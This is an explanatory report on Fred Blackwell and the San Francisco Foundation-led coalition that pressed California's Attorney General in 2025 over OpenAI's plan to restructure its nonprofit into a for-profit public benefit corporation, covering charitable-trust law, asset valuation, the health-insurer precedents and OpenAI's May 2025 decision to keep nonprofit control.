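# Fred Blackwell's push for scrutiny of OpenAI's for-profit restructuring

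## Who is Fred Blackwell, and what was OpenAI planning to change?

Fred Blackwell heads the San Francisco Foundation, a charity that pools donors' money and makes grants across the Bay Area. In 2025 he helped lead EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of California foundations, nonprofits and labor groups that asked the state's Attorney General to halt the restructuring of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. OpenAI had started as a charity, and Blackwell wanted the charity's assets to keep serving the public after a for-profit company took over the business.

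Blackwell's objection was narrow. "We are not opposed to any conversion of nonprofit to for-profit," he said in KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* in April 2025, and he declined to judge whether AI was good or bad. (A conversion is the change of a charity, or of the business it controls, into a for-profit. OpenAI rejects the word for its own case.) He asked for a proper accounting of the assets and for an independent entity at the end of the process. A few months earlier, in San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Requests Attorney General Action to Protect OpenAI's Charitable Assets* (2025), he had given a reason closer to his foundation's work. He said the charitable assets (everything of value that a charity holds and may use only for its stated charitable purpose) should stay with the public, above all in the communities most exposed to the inequities and harms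 associated with AI.

### Blackwell's career and the San Francisco Foundation

Blackwell, an Oakland native, studied urban studies at Morehouse College and city planning at UC Berkeley, according to the San Francisco Foundation's biography, *Fred Blackwell*. He first worked at the foundation in the 1990s as a fellow in neighborhood and community development, then managed its multiyear community program in West Oakland. He also ran an initiative in Oakland's Lower San Antonio neighborhood for the Annie E. Casey Foundation, a national charity.

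In 2005 he joined the San Francisco Mayor's Office of Community Development, and he later became its director. Mayor Gavin Newsom nominated him in August 2007 to run the San Francisco Redevelopment Agency, and the agency's commission approved him 7 to 0 (Phelan, 2007, *Redevelopment's new face*). The agency dated from 1948 and had a mission to remove "blight". In the 1960s its projects had pushed large numbers of Black residents out of the Western Addition neighborhood. In 2007 it was also in the middle of a contested deal that gave the developer Lennar the right to build 6,500 homes around the old Hunters Point shipyard. Blackwell admitted to the commission that he had not been eager when his name came up, and he told Phelan that "the legacy of redevelopment and urban renewal is not a good one."

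He moved across the bay in October 2011 to become Oakland's assistant city administrator, where, according to the Associated Press (2014), he courted developers and worked to keep the city's three professional sports teams. In March 2014 Mayor Jean Quan named him city administrator, the city's most senior unelected post, to replace the departing administrator. On 2 April he announced that he was leaving to run the San Francisco Foundation. This was less than a month after his promotion, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Where Will Fred Blackwell Take The San Francisco Foundation?* He agreed to stay through mid-June to help with the handover.

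The San Francisco Foundation lists Blackwell as Oakland's "interim" city administrator, while the Associated Press called him city administrator. KQED's *Oakland City Administrator Deanna Santana Resigns* noted that the appointment still needed the City Council's confirmation, which may explain the word "interim".

Blackwell has led the foundation since 2014. It was founded in 1948 as a community foundation, which San Francisco Foundation's *About Us* defines as a grantmaking public charity that works to improve life in one region. When he took the job, the Associated Press described it as giving away tens of millions of dollars a year. San Francisco Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) put total assets at $1.9 billion and the year's grants at $216 million, spread over 3,209 nonprofits. Blackwell does not direct most of the grants. Donor-advised funds, whose donors recommend where the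 money goes, supplied $158 million, and the foundation's own programs supplied $49.5 million. Under Blackwell, those programs follow what the foundation calls an equity agenda, meaning racial equity and economic inclusion. Its stated goals are jobs, affordable housing and political voice.

Blackwell was still chief executive in November 2026. That month the San Francisco Foundation (2026) announced that Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, had committed $50 million to a donor-advised fund there for grants to local community organizations by the end of 2027. The dispute over OpenAI's restructuring had ended in a settlement about a year earlier.

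### OpenAI's structure from 2015 to 2024

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a Delaware nonprofit corporation, OpenAI, Inc. (hereafter "the nonprofit"), on 8 December 2015. Its purpose, under its founding certificate, was to fund and distribute AI technology that would benefit the public. Another clause made its property "irrevocably dedicated" to that purpose and barred any of its income or assets from going to directors, officers or other private persons. San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), the coalition's main legal filing, reproduces both passages, and much of the later argument depends on the second. The nonprofit was funded by donations, which OpenAI (2024) later put at $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Musk, plus computing credits and discounts from Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

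By 2019 OpenAI estimated that it would have to raise about $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Donations would not be enough, and investors who put in that much expect a return, which a charity cannot pay. So in March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, and moved most of its staff into it.

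The subsidiary was a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a cap, which OpenAI negotiated with each investor in advance, and anything above it went to the nonprofit. OpenAI set the cap for the first round of investors at 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $1 million could receive at most $100 million. The nonprofit's board also controlled the subsidiary. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake in it, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts.

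The nonprofit therefore held both control of the business and a claim on any profit left after investors reached their caps. That claim could be worth an enormous amount or nothing. The San Francisco Foundation and its fellow petitioners thought it was closer to nothing, since a hundredfold return is so rare that the cap "might be entirely theoretical". They also cited reports on the terms for Microsoft, which by their count had invested about $13 billion. Microsoft would reportedly take 75 percent of profits until it recovered its money and 49 percent after that, up to a cap of apparently $92 billion, while the nonprofit received 2 percent. These figures came from press and investor commentary, and the petitioners acknowledged that the contracts are not fully public, so the percentages are best read as estimates.

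Control was the firmer of the two, at least on paper. That control was tested in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". A majority of employees threatened to quit unless he returned. The petitioners say Microsoft also made threats. Altman soon returned as chief executive, the board members who had opposed him resigned, and the new board gave Microsoft a non-voting observer's seat, which Microsoft gave up eight months later. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

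The petitioners treat this episode as proof that the nonprofit could no longer protect its own assets, which slightly overstates what happened. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman and used it, but backed down when employees who held equity in the company said they would leave. A board with better preparation or more public support might have held out, and the nonprofit's formal rights were the same in December 2023 as in October. Still, the episode gave people reason to rely less on those rights to restrain the business.

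### The plan of 27 December 2024

OpenAI was under pressure to change its structure because of the cost of its work. It lost about $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion. In October of that year it raised $6.6 billion from investors. According to press reports the petitioners cite, that investment would turn into debt if OpenAI did not become a for-profit business within two years. KQED reported in 2025 that tens of billions of dollars promised by the Japanese investor SoftBank also depended on the change.

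OpenAI set out its plan in a post on 27 December 2024. It wrote that investors were willing to back the company but, at this scale, needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". The existing for-profit would become a Delaware public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. Directors of this type of for-profit company must balance shareholders' interests, the interests of others affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public benefit, in this case OpenAI's mission. The nonprofit would exchange its interest in the old company for shares in the new one, at a value set by independent financial advisers. It would then hire its own leadership and staff and run charitable projects "in sectors such as health care, education, and science".

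OpenAI presented this as a gain for the charity. It said the shares would make the nonprofit one of the best-resourced in history, multiply what the original donors had given, and let it do more than supervise a company. OpenAI also objected that the old structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people who would fund the mission. That is a fair description of how a charity's board works, but whether it is a defect depends on what one thinks the board was for.

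The post was less clear about what the nonprofit would give up. OpenAI wrote that the new corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", but did not say whether the nonprofit would keep any power over the corporation itself. The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company* noted that the company had stopped short of saying that control would move. Critics mostly assumed that it would. Not For Private Gain's *November Update* described the proposal as a typical public benefit corporation beside an entirely separate nonprofit, whose philanthropy would have no explicit connection to AI safety. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, the legal scholar Gad Weiss (2026) similarly writes that the changes would have affected the nonprofit's undisputed control, the caps on returns, and managers' legal duty to put safety ahead of profit.

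If the critics read the plan correctly, the nonprofit would give up control of the business and its claim on all profits above the caps in exchange for shares. The fairness of that trade would depend on the number of shares, which OpenAI had not published as of December 2024. It is also not obvious how an adviser should value control over a company that expects to build AGI.

### California's authority over a Delaware charity

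An ordinary company has shareholders who can sue if its directors give its property away. A charity has none, and its beneficiaries are the public at large. American law fills the gap by attaching a duty to the property, called a charitable trust, and by letting the state's Attorney General enforce it on the public's behalf. California's Supreme Court affirmed that role in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* in 1964, and the state's Government Code gives the Attorney General "primary responsibility" for supervising charitable trusts. (The same section of the code mentions "public benefit corporations". In California law that is a kind of nonprofit, and has nothing to do with the Delaware for-profit of the same name.)

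OpenAI, Inc. is a Delaware corporation, though, and under the internal affairs doctrine the law of the state of incorporation governs a corporation's internal business. The San Francisco Foundation and the other petitioners argued that Delaware law governs how the nonprofit adopts bylaws and holds meetings but not the trust over its assets, because California courts recognize an exception where a different state has the more significant relationship to the parties and the transaction. The nonprofit has had its headquarters in California from the start, built up its assets there, and registered with the California Attorney General's registry of charities in 2017. California's statute also covers out-of-state charities that do business or hold property in the state for charitable purposes. The Attorney General may investigate the transactions of any charity the statute covers, summon people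 to testify under oath and demand documents.

People who wanted the Attorney General to act made this argument, but his office had already proceeded on much the same basis. OpenAI also had to satisfy Delaware's Attorney General, Kathy Jennings. Her review lasted more than a year, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), and in October 2025 she declared that she had no objection.

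California began its inquiry before OpenAI published its plan. On 6 December 2024 Christopher Lamerdin, a deputy to Attorney General Rob Bonta, wrote to the company about its reported conversion. Lamerdin cited the "irrevocably dedicated" clause and the office's responsibility for assets held in charitable trust. He asked OpenAI to explain by 8 January how it planned to transfer assets out of the nonprofit, what the restructuring would consist of, and what the assets were worth. When The Markup later asked whether OpenAI had answered, Bonta's office would not comment on what it described as an ongoing investigation.

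Others had been pressing for such an inquiry for a year. The consumer group Public Citizen began writing to the attorneys general of both states after the failed attempt to dismiss Altman, arguing that OpenAI no longer behaved like a nonprofit. When news of a conversion broke, Public Citizen (2024) wrote to Bonta again on 30 September, saying the charity's assets would have to go to charitable use. Musk had sued that summer, and on 12 December Meta, a direct competitor, urged Bonta to block the change. Blackwell's coalition sent its first letter, with 27 signatures, on 29 January 2025, nearly eight weeks after Lamerdin's. Blackwell signed it alongside Orson Aguilar of LatinoProsperity, a nonprofit that works to close the Latino wealth gap. LatinoProsperity and the San Francisco Foundation led the coalition together.

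## Do OpenAI's nonprofit assets belong to the public?

The coalition asked Attorney General Rob Bonta to investigate whether OpenAI had obeyed the laws on nonprofit assets in its letter of 29 January 2025, San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Request for Attorney General Action* (2025). It also asked him to sue to stop the restructuring until the assets had been independently valued and were governed free of the profit motive. Blackwell was the first of the letter's 27 signatories. The letter shows some haste. Its first page has the wrong year, and a footnote on Delaware law ends with "CITE" in place of a reference.

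The petition of 9 April was the fuller document. It ran to 29 pages and had the support of more than 50 organizations, by then including labor groups such as the California Teamsters Public Affairs Council and United Domestic Workers. Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025) described it as a formal step that would oblige Bonta to respond. The petitioners asked for an investigation with forensic accounting, followed by a lawsuit to obtain:

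- an injunction against the restructuring until OpenAI had fully addressed all concerns about assets, control and purpose;
- a full accounting of everything the nonprofit had received, spent, invested and developed;
- a valuation at fair market value that counted the nonprofit's right to control OpenAI and came to at least $97.4 billion;
- the transfer of all the charitable assets to new or existing charities fully independent of OpenAI.

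Blackwell's public statements were milder than the petition, in which the coalition accused OpenAI of breaking charity law for years. "This isn't about trying to stop the conversion of nonprofit to for-profit," he told Politico, as quoted in the San Francisco Foundation's *News Round-Up*. He said he wanted only to make sure that assets built up for the public good continued to serve it, which matches what he told KQED. That position is compatible with seeking an injunction, because the injunction would let OpenAI go ahead once the assets were safe.

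The coalition argued that the nonprofit holds its assets in charitable trust, that a public benefit corporation cannot carry out that trust, and that the nonprofit's board has shown it cannot protect the assets. It concluded that the Attorney General should move them to independent charities, as the state did with health insurers' assets in the 1990s. OpenAI's lawyers answered on 15 May in a 13-page letter, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). Ten days earlier OpenAI had announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, so the lawyers were defending a different plan from the one the petitioners had attacked.

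### What the nonprofit holds in trust

In California, a corporation organized solely for charitable purposes holds its assets in charitable trust even if no donor wrote a trust deed. The law treats property the corporation accepts as if the donor had expressly limited its use. The petitioners took this rule from California cases of the 1950s and 1960s. They had little trouble applying it to OpenAI because its founding certificate limited it to charitable and educational purposes, and its tax filing for 2018 presented its research as charitable work.

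The trust's scope was harder to define. The nonprofit took in almost $50 million in donations and grants in 2018. While OpenAI was still purely a charity, its researchers released OpenAI Gym, a toolkit for testing learning algorithms, and GPT-2, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. They also built most of the system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. The San Francisco Foundation and its fellow petitioners argued that, besides the money, the trust covers this research, the staff who did it and the organization that brought them together. OpenAI moved most of this into its for-profit subsidiary in March 2019. The petitioners said the transfer would have been plainly unlawful if the nonprofit's board had not controlled the subsidiary.

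OpenAI's lawyers argued that the coalition would lose even if a trust existed, which they did not concede. They wrote that the nonprofit's charitable assets are "principally" its equity interests. In 2019, the nonprofit received a capped stake in exchange for the assets it transferred, in addition to its claim to any profits above the investors' caps. The board had commissioned an independent valuation to set a fair price. A charity may exchange one asset for another of equal value, so by the lawyers' account no assets were diverted. The lawyers also argued that the coalition's precedents involved different circumstances. One concerned telemarketers who solicited donations under false pretenses, and two others concerned charities accused of handing assets to their own members.

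This is a good answer if the price in 2019 was fair. OpenAI's letter does not state the valuation or name the valuer. The petitioners had also asked about later deals that reduced the nonprofit's share, and a fair price in 2019 would not show that a 2023 deal was fair. OpenAI says it negotiated all its arrangements with Microsoft at arm's length. The two sides also disagreed on whether OpenAI had reported the 2019 transfer to the Attorney General. OpenAI's lawyers said it had, citing a filing dated November 2020, some twenty months after the transfer. An accounting could settle most of these questions of fact, so the dispute supports the coalition's call for an investigation more than its call for a transfer of assets.

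Musk's lawsuit also raised the trust question but did not resolve it. In May 2026 a jury in Oakland found that Musk had sued too late, and the court dismissed his claim of breach of charitable trust, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, had argued that Musk had no trust to enforce because he donated without conditions (Michigan Public, 2026). A ruling for OpenAI on Musk's gifts might not have defeated the coalition's theory, which relied on the charter, which covers everything the nonprofit owns, and on the Attorney General's power to enforce it.

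The petitioners also argued that OpenAI had violated federal tax law by promising investors such large shares of its profits. A tax-exempt charity may not let its earnings benefit private parties. OpenAI's lawyers replied that charities may run for-profit businesses, citing the Mozilla Foundation, which controls the company that makes the Firefox browser. The comparison is imperfect because Mozilla's foundation owns all of its company, while outside investors hold claims on most of OpenAI's profits. The lawyers had a stronger procedural point, which was that Bonta's office had described tax status as a matter for the Internal Revenue Service when it refused Musk permission to sue on the state's behalf in April 2025.

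### Whether a public benefit corporation can carry the duty

The petitioners objected to putting a public benefit corporation in charge of the business because outsiders cannot force such a company to pursue its stated benefit. Under Delaware law, its directors owe no duty to the public, and only owners with a substantial stake can sue over how the directors balance that benefit against other interests. An Attorney General can take a charity's directors to court but has no such power over the directors of a public benefit corporation.

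Rose Chan Loui, a nonprofit law specialist whose work the petitioners cited, took a similar view in Chicago Booth's podcast episode *Profit or Purpose?*. She said the form gives a for-profit company permission to consider public goods. She answered "It's good PR" when a host asked what such an aspiration means.

OpenAI's lawyers replied that it was "just not true" that OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. They said the nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint the new company's directors and could remove them at any time for any reason. The company would also need the nonprofit's consent to change the mission or to sell itself. The denial was unfair to the petitioners. As the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* (2025), they had accurately described OpenAI's plan as the public understood it in April, and OpenAI had since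 changed it.

Lovely also argued that control does not fully answer the objection. The power to dismiss directors does not change their legal duties while they hold office. The operating agreement of OpenAI's existing for-profit puts the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit, whereas the directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh the two. Legal scholars found no case in which a court had held a Delaware public benefit corporation liable for failing to pursue its mission.

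Still, the nonprofit's control would close part of the gap. As a large shareholder, the nonprofit could presumably bring the lawsuit that the public can't bring under Delaware law, and Bonta would still supervise the nonprofit. But this protection would depend on the nonprofit board's willingness to confront the company.

### The board's record

The petitioners thought the board had already failed that test. They cited its failed dismissal of Altman in November 2023 and things that directors had learned late or not at all. Altman had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund with $175 million in commitments, and did not give it up until March 2024. They alleged that he had also misled the directors about how limited OpenAI's safety processes were. They added that the board learned of GPT-2's full release from Twitter, but this seems to be a mistake, since the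 headline of the article they cite refers to the launch of ChatGPT.

These allegations were central to the legal argument. The petitioners relied on two federal cases about hospitals and surgery centers that had gone into business with for-profit partners. They read these cases as requiring the charity to keep real control of the joint business. On that reading, the 2019 transfer would lose its justification if the board controlled OpenAI only on paper.

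OpenAI says the nonprofit "emerged stronger than ever" from 2023. In the following months it added five independent directors, adopted a stricter conflict-of-interest policy, set up a whistleblower hotline and created a Mission & Strategy Committee. OpenAI's lawyers also wrote that there was "zero support" for the petitioners' "outrageous claim" that employees had backed Altman to protect their own money.

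There was some support for it. A former employee who had signed the letter backing Altman told Lovely that OpenAI was then partway through a tender offer, a sale of employees' shares. Employees, including this one, "had millions of dollars on the line", and Altman loyalists now held a supermajority on the board, by the same account. This account comes from one anonymous person, and hundreds of employees signed. Reforms such as a hotline and better conflict-of-interest rules should help directors learn of problems sooner, which would have been useful in 2023, but they do little about the threat of mass resignation that made the board back down.

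### The health-care conversions of the 1990s

The coalition's proposed remedy had precedents in California. In January 1993 Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, moved most of its managed-care business into a for-profit subsidiary called WellPoint. Under pressure from the Attorney General's office and the state agency that oversaw health plans, the insurer agreed to put cash and stock worth more than $3 billion into two foundations that it would not control, The California Healthcare Foundation and The California Endowment. When the insurer Health Net became a for-profit company, it had to set up The California Wellness Foundation with $300 million in cash and 80 percent of the new company's stock. The coalition cited a 1997 estimate that similar health conversions had produced more than 60 foundations with a total of about $10 billion.

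Two of these foundations, The California Endowment and The California Wellness Foundation, signed the coalition's letter and its petition. Richard Tate, chief executive of The California Wellness Foundation, said in San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* that his organization exists because attorneys general had made sure that ordinary Californians benefited from the conversions. But Robert Ross, a former head of The California Endowment, was by then a member of the commission that OpenAI had set up to advise on its charitable work.

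OpenAI's lawyers addressed the precedent in a footnote, writing that the nonprofit was not converting and that the earlier actions had relied on a statute that covers only health facilities.

The statute does distinguish the two cases, but probably less than the footnote implies. It was passed in 1996, which the coalition described as the legislature's response to conversions in the health sector, and it requires public input, an independent valuation and the Attorney General's written consent. Blue Cross had moved its business three years earlier, so the state seems to have begun pressing Blue Cross without this law. But the state had a health-plan regulator to help it then. With OpenAI, Bonta would have had to rely on general charity law and his own bargaining power.

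The Blue Cross case bears on whether OpenAI's restructuring was a conversion. Blue Cross moved its business into a subsidiary, as OpenAI did in 2019. The insurers' charitable wealth then went to foundations with no role in running the business, while OpenAI's nonprofit would keep control of the company and hold a large block of its shares. The coalition objected to those continuing ties, which OpenAI presented as a safeguard.

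### What the assets were worth

The coalition used three figures, two for the whole of OpenAI and one for the nonprofit's assets alone. Investors valued the company at $157 billion in October 2024, and press reports put it at $300 billion by February 2025. The same month, a group of investors led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. Altman rejected the offer immediately.

In its publicity, the coalition treated the value of the whole business as the nonprofit's. In January, the San Francisco Foundation referred to nonprofit assets worth as much as $157 billion. In April, Blackwell called on Bonta to stop OpenAI from enriching investors with "over $300 billion in nonprofit assets". This overstates the nonprofit's share, because Microsoft and other investors held large claims on the company's profits. Some of the $300 billion also appears to have been new money. According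 to a report the petitioners cited, SoftBank was investing $40 billion at a valuation of $260 billion, for a total of $300 billion.

The petition's claim was more careful than that of the press release announcing it, since it set a minimum of $97.4 billion. That is about 32 percent of $300 billion, or 62 percent of the older $157 billion valuation.

This bid is weaker evidence of a minimum price than an actual offer usually is. OpenAI's lawyers called it a sham by a competitor who wanted to disrupt OpenAI's fundraising, and said it was irrelevant anyway because control was not changing hands. Fidelity's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* supports their case by reporting that Musk's lawyer wrote that Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if its nonprofit structure stayed the same. The bid was therefore a price for control as well as for a share of the profits.

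If the nonprofit kept all its control, OpenAI would owe it a fair price only for its financial interest, and the $97.4 billion bid would be little help in setting that price. But if Lovely was right that the new structure weakens the nonprofit's authority over the business, the nonprofit should also be paid for the control it was giving up. OpenAI's change of plan therefore weakened the case for the $97.4 billion figure more than the case for the coalition's demand that a valuation include control.

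The lawyers also linked the coalition to Musk more directly, writing that its positions "echo those of OpenAI's competitors who stand to gain from its downfall". Orson Aguilar, who led the coalition with Blackwell, complained to Lovely that OpenAI was implying they were working with Musk for commercial reasons.

### Public benefit and charitable purpose

The nonprofit owns the assets, so they belong to the public only in a loose sense. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, from a separate group of critics, calls the public OpenAI's beneficiaries, but no Californian can claim a share, and the state cannot redirect the assets to whatever it thinks most useful. Chan Loui describes a nonprofit's purpose as a binding commitment to the public that the law makes hard to abandon. Since 2020, OpenAI's stated purpose has been to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity".

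The petitioners cited a case that shows how strictly a court may read such a commitment. In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), a California appeals court ruled that a corporation that had long operated a hospital could not use its assets to fund medical clinics. The court wrote that "the issue is not the desirability of the new use". The petitioners raised the case because OpenAI had changed its own purpose in 2020, when it dropped a commitment to seek to release its technology as open source. They admitted there are serious arguments against open-source AI, and OpenAI's lawyers did not respond to the point.

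The same rule would bind any charity that received the assets. If clinics were too different from a hospital, the affordable housing and job programs that the San Francisco Foundation supports would probably be too different from work on AGI. The rule is also a problem for OpenAI, whose December 2024 plan was for the nonprofit to run charitable projects in health care, education and science. But the 2020 purpose clause also allows the nonprofit to help distribute the benefits of AGI and to support "related educational, economic, and safety policy research and initiatives". A program to retrain workers who lose their jobs to AI might qualify, though it is hard to say where a court would draw the line. The petitioners stayed within this limit when they asked for recipients able to "advance the charitable purposes". The press release used the broader phrase "in service of the public" to describe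 how the funds should be used.

OpenAI's charitable purpose also makes a cash settlement harder to justify than it was in the 1990s. When a charity gives up a health insurer for money, that money can still be spent on health. OpenAI's nonprofit exists to make AGI benefit everyone, and control of a leading AGI company may be worth more to that purpose than any sum it could receive in exchange. Not For Private Gain argued that giving up control would exceed the nonprofit's legal powers. The coalition asked Bonta to include control in the price, which implies that OpenAI could buy it. A court that followed *Queen of Angels* closely might decide that the nonprofit could not sell control.

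## How did the campaign go on through 2025?

On 15 April 2025, six days after the coalition filed its petition, OpenAI named four advisers to a commission that would guide its nonprofit's charitable work. One adviser, Robert Ross, was a former chief executive of The California Endowment, which had signed the petition, and the commission's convener, Daniel Zingale, was a former senior vice president there. The other advisers were Dolores Huerta, who co-founded the United Farm Workers union, Monica Lozano, a former chief executive of a Spanish-language media company, and Jack Oliver, a former co-chairman of the anti-poverty ONE Campaign.

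### The nonprofit commission

Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI taps high-profile advisors for its nonprofit*, suggested that the commission was only partly about philanthropy. OpenAI needed Bonta's approval, and respected Californians could help persuade him that it still took its charitable mission seriously. OpenAI had announced the commission earlier in April, before it named any members, so the petition may not have prompted it. The coalition's January letter is a more plausible influence, though OpenAI had other critics by then. Orson Aguilar, the coalition's other leader, dismissed the commission as a publicity stunt.

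The commission asked charities for ideas on how the nonprofit could help in areas such as health and education. It contacted all the petitioners, as OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta in May. In July, the OpenAI Nonprofit Commission (2025) reported "genuine enthusiasm" for OpenAI's mission but "understandable questions" about how to carry it out in a world where "all" too often means "some". It praised the public accountability that comes with being a nonprofit.

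In a statement on 17 July, OpenAI's board thanked the commission and described its findings as independent (OpenAI, 2025). The board also restated the commission's task, which was to gather views on how OpenAI's philanthropy could address long-term systemic problems. That task did not include the coalition's main questions, which were what the nonprofit's assets were worth and who should control them.

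### Musk and Not For Private Gain

Elon Musk was suing to stop the restructuring and had asked the state to join the case. Bonta's office declined in a letter dated 14 April. According to Reuters, the office wrote that Musk had not shown how joining would benefit the public and that he seemed to want OpenAI's charitable assets for his own purposes.

Musk's lawyer responded by pointing to other critics of OpenAI, including a coalition of labor and charitable organizations. This was awkward for Blackwell's side. The coalition was not a party to Musk's case and had asked Bonta to bring his own. But its petition relied on Musk's bid, and OpenAI's lawyers later used that overlap against it.

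On 23 April another group published an open letter under the name Not For Private Gain. More than 30 people signed it, including nine former OpenAI employees and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They asked both attorneys general to halt the restructuring and make sure the nonprofit kept control of the company. They argued that if the nonprofit lost control, the attorneys general would lose their power to oversee how OpenAI developed AGI.

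Goldman (2025) pointed out in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* that the two groups had different aims. The coalition concentrated on getting fair value for the nonprofit's assets and moving them to charities independent of OpenAI. Not For Private Gain cared mainly about who would control the technology. If OpenAI had paid independent charities $150 billion for the nonprofit's stake and control, the coalition might have counted that as a success, but Not For Private Gain would have failed in its main aim.

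### The change of plan on 5 May

OpenAI announced on 5 May that the nonprofit would keep control. The for-profit business would still become a public benefit corporation, with the nonprofit as a large shareholder.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office said it was still in talks with OpenAI, Fortune (2025) reported. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings said she would review whether the nonprofit "retains appropriate control over the for-profit entity", according to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025).

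In press comments collected by the San Francisco Foundation, Blackwell welcomed OpenAI's response to critics but said the announcement didn't address "the fundamental problem at issue", the nonprofit's "independence from profit-seeking". He said that if OpenAI was serious about benefiting humanity, it should "transfer its charitable assets over to an independent public trust" with no connection to for-profit interests.

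The new plan is hard to reconcile with Blackwell's demand for complete separation. OpenAI had addressed the fear that the nonprofit would lose control, but doing so tied the nonprofit's future more closely to the business. Blackwell's statement did not explain who would run the independent trust or whether the trust would hold OpenAI shares.

Not For Private Gain had more reason to be pleased, but it also objected, and it wrote to the attorneys general again the following week. Semafor's *OpenAI’s for-profit plan switch isn’t enough, opponents say* (2025) reported that the group wanted more clarity and stronger safeguards. The group had listed six protections in the existing structure. It said that the new plan would remove one of them, the caps on investors' profits, and that the other five were still at risk. Tyler Whitmer, one of its organizers, told Lovely that the power to hire and fire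 the new company's directors was "a far cry from the direct control" that the nonprofit already had.

SoftBank, which could withdraw $10 billion of its investment if the restructuring failed, seemed unworried by the announcement. Its finance chief told investors that from SoftBank's perspective "nothing has really changed", according to Lovely's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*.

### Did the coalition cause the change?

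OpenAI's own explanation gives the coalition some credit. Its lawyers told Bonta that the nonprofit's board had made the decision after "consultation with civic leaders" and talks with both attorneys general. They did not name these leaders, but in the same letter they referred to the "civic and nonprofit leaders who filed this Petition". Aguilar also said in April that he and Blackwell had recently met OpenAI executives, who were eager to hear their thoughts on the mission but shared no details of the plan. OpenAI therefore probably counted the coalition among the civic leaders it consulted. But the lawyers were writing to the official who had to rule on the coalition's complaint, so they had reason to show that OpenAI listened to its critics.

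The attorneys general probably mattered more. Either could have sued to block the plan, and OpenAI had to complete the restructuring by the end of 2025 to secure all of its $40 billion funding round. A long legal fight with California or Delaware could have cost OpenAI much of that money even if it eventually won. Bonta's inquiry also began before the coalition sent its first letter, so the coalition cannot have caused it.

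OpenAI faced plenty of other pressure. Before the coalition appealed to Bonta, Public Citizen and Meta had both urged him to act. In April, twelve former employees asked the court for permission to support part of Musk's case, and Not For Private Gain published its letter less than two weeks before OpenAI announced the change. In the week before the announcement, a federal judge dismissed some of Musk's claims but allowed others to go to trial.

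OpenAI's concession also fits Not For Private Gain's demands better than the coalition's. The petition objected to the nonprofit's loss of control, but its proposed remedy was to value the charitable assets and move them elsewhere, and OpenAI offered neither on 5 May. Jennings's statement that day was also about control. This is only weak evidence of who persuaded OpenAI, since a company under pressure from several groups might choose the easiest concession.

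The coalition may have influenced OpenAI indirectly by making it harder for Bonta to approve the first plan. Bonta is an elected official, and more than 50 California organizations had publicly asked him to stop the plan. But the best evidence for this would be his discussions with OpenAI, which are private. Nonprofit Quarterly reported that the coalition met Bonta in May but did not give the date, so the meeting may have come after OpenAI changed its plan.

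Whitmer later discussed the outcome in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *OpenAI*, which has a section titled "Scrappy resistance probably worked". That claim seems right for the critics as a group. It's much harder to say whether OpenAI would have kept its original plan if the coalition had never existed, but the other sources of pressure suggest that it would not have.

### From the May meeting to the autumn

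OpenAI took a friendlier tone with the coalition's members than with Bonta. In an email to individual members, its representatives proposed a partnership "built on trust, transparency, and shared goals". Its lawyers' letter to Bonta mentioned Musk nearly twenty times by Lovely's count. Aguilar forwarded both documents to Lovely, who considered the approach two-faced. Members who read both had good reason to doubt the offer of partnership, although lawyers answering a formal accusation are usually combative.

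After meeting with Bonta, the coalition sent him an urgent letter in June, again asking him to investigate the nonprofit's structure. It also cited OpenAI's renegotiation of its terms with Microsoft and other investors as a sign that the company was putting profit first.

The coalition's proposal seems to have changed by then or soon afterwards. The petition had demanded that all the charitable assets be transferred, but Nonprofit Quarterly later described the coalition as seeking to transfer the assets "unrelated to its commercial operations" to an independent nonprofit with a board chosen through an open process. The nonprofit would also have authority to monitor OpenAI's commercial business and enforce oversight. If the magazine's summary is accurate, the coalition was asking for fewer assets than before but more power over the company, which brought its position closer to that of Not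 For Private Gain.

On 4 August, the two groups and The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors technology companies, published an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the San Francisco Foundation. Encode (2025), an AI advocacy group whose general counsel helped write Not For Private Gain's letter, announced the August letter and referred to the "newly-named EyesOnOpenAI Coalition". The coalition had been campaigning for six months by then, at first without a name.

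The August letter contained seven questions for OpenAI, on subjects such as its legal duty to the mission, the profit caps, directors' financial conflicts and plans for commercializing AGI. Encode's summary of the questions includes no request for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets, which the coalition had wanted since January. The letter therefore reflected Not For Private Gain's priorities more than Blackwell's, although the questions about profit caps and conflicts of interest mattered to both.

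Encode said the coalition had more than 60 organizations. The January letter had 27 signatures, and most of the growth since then had come by April, when Bloomberg Law counted about 60 members.

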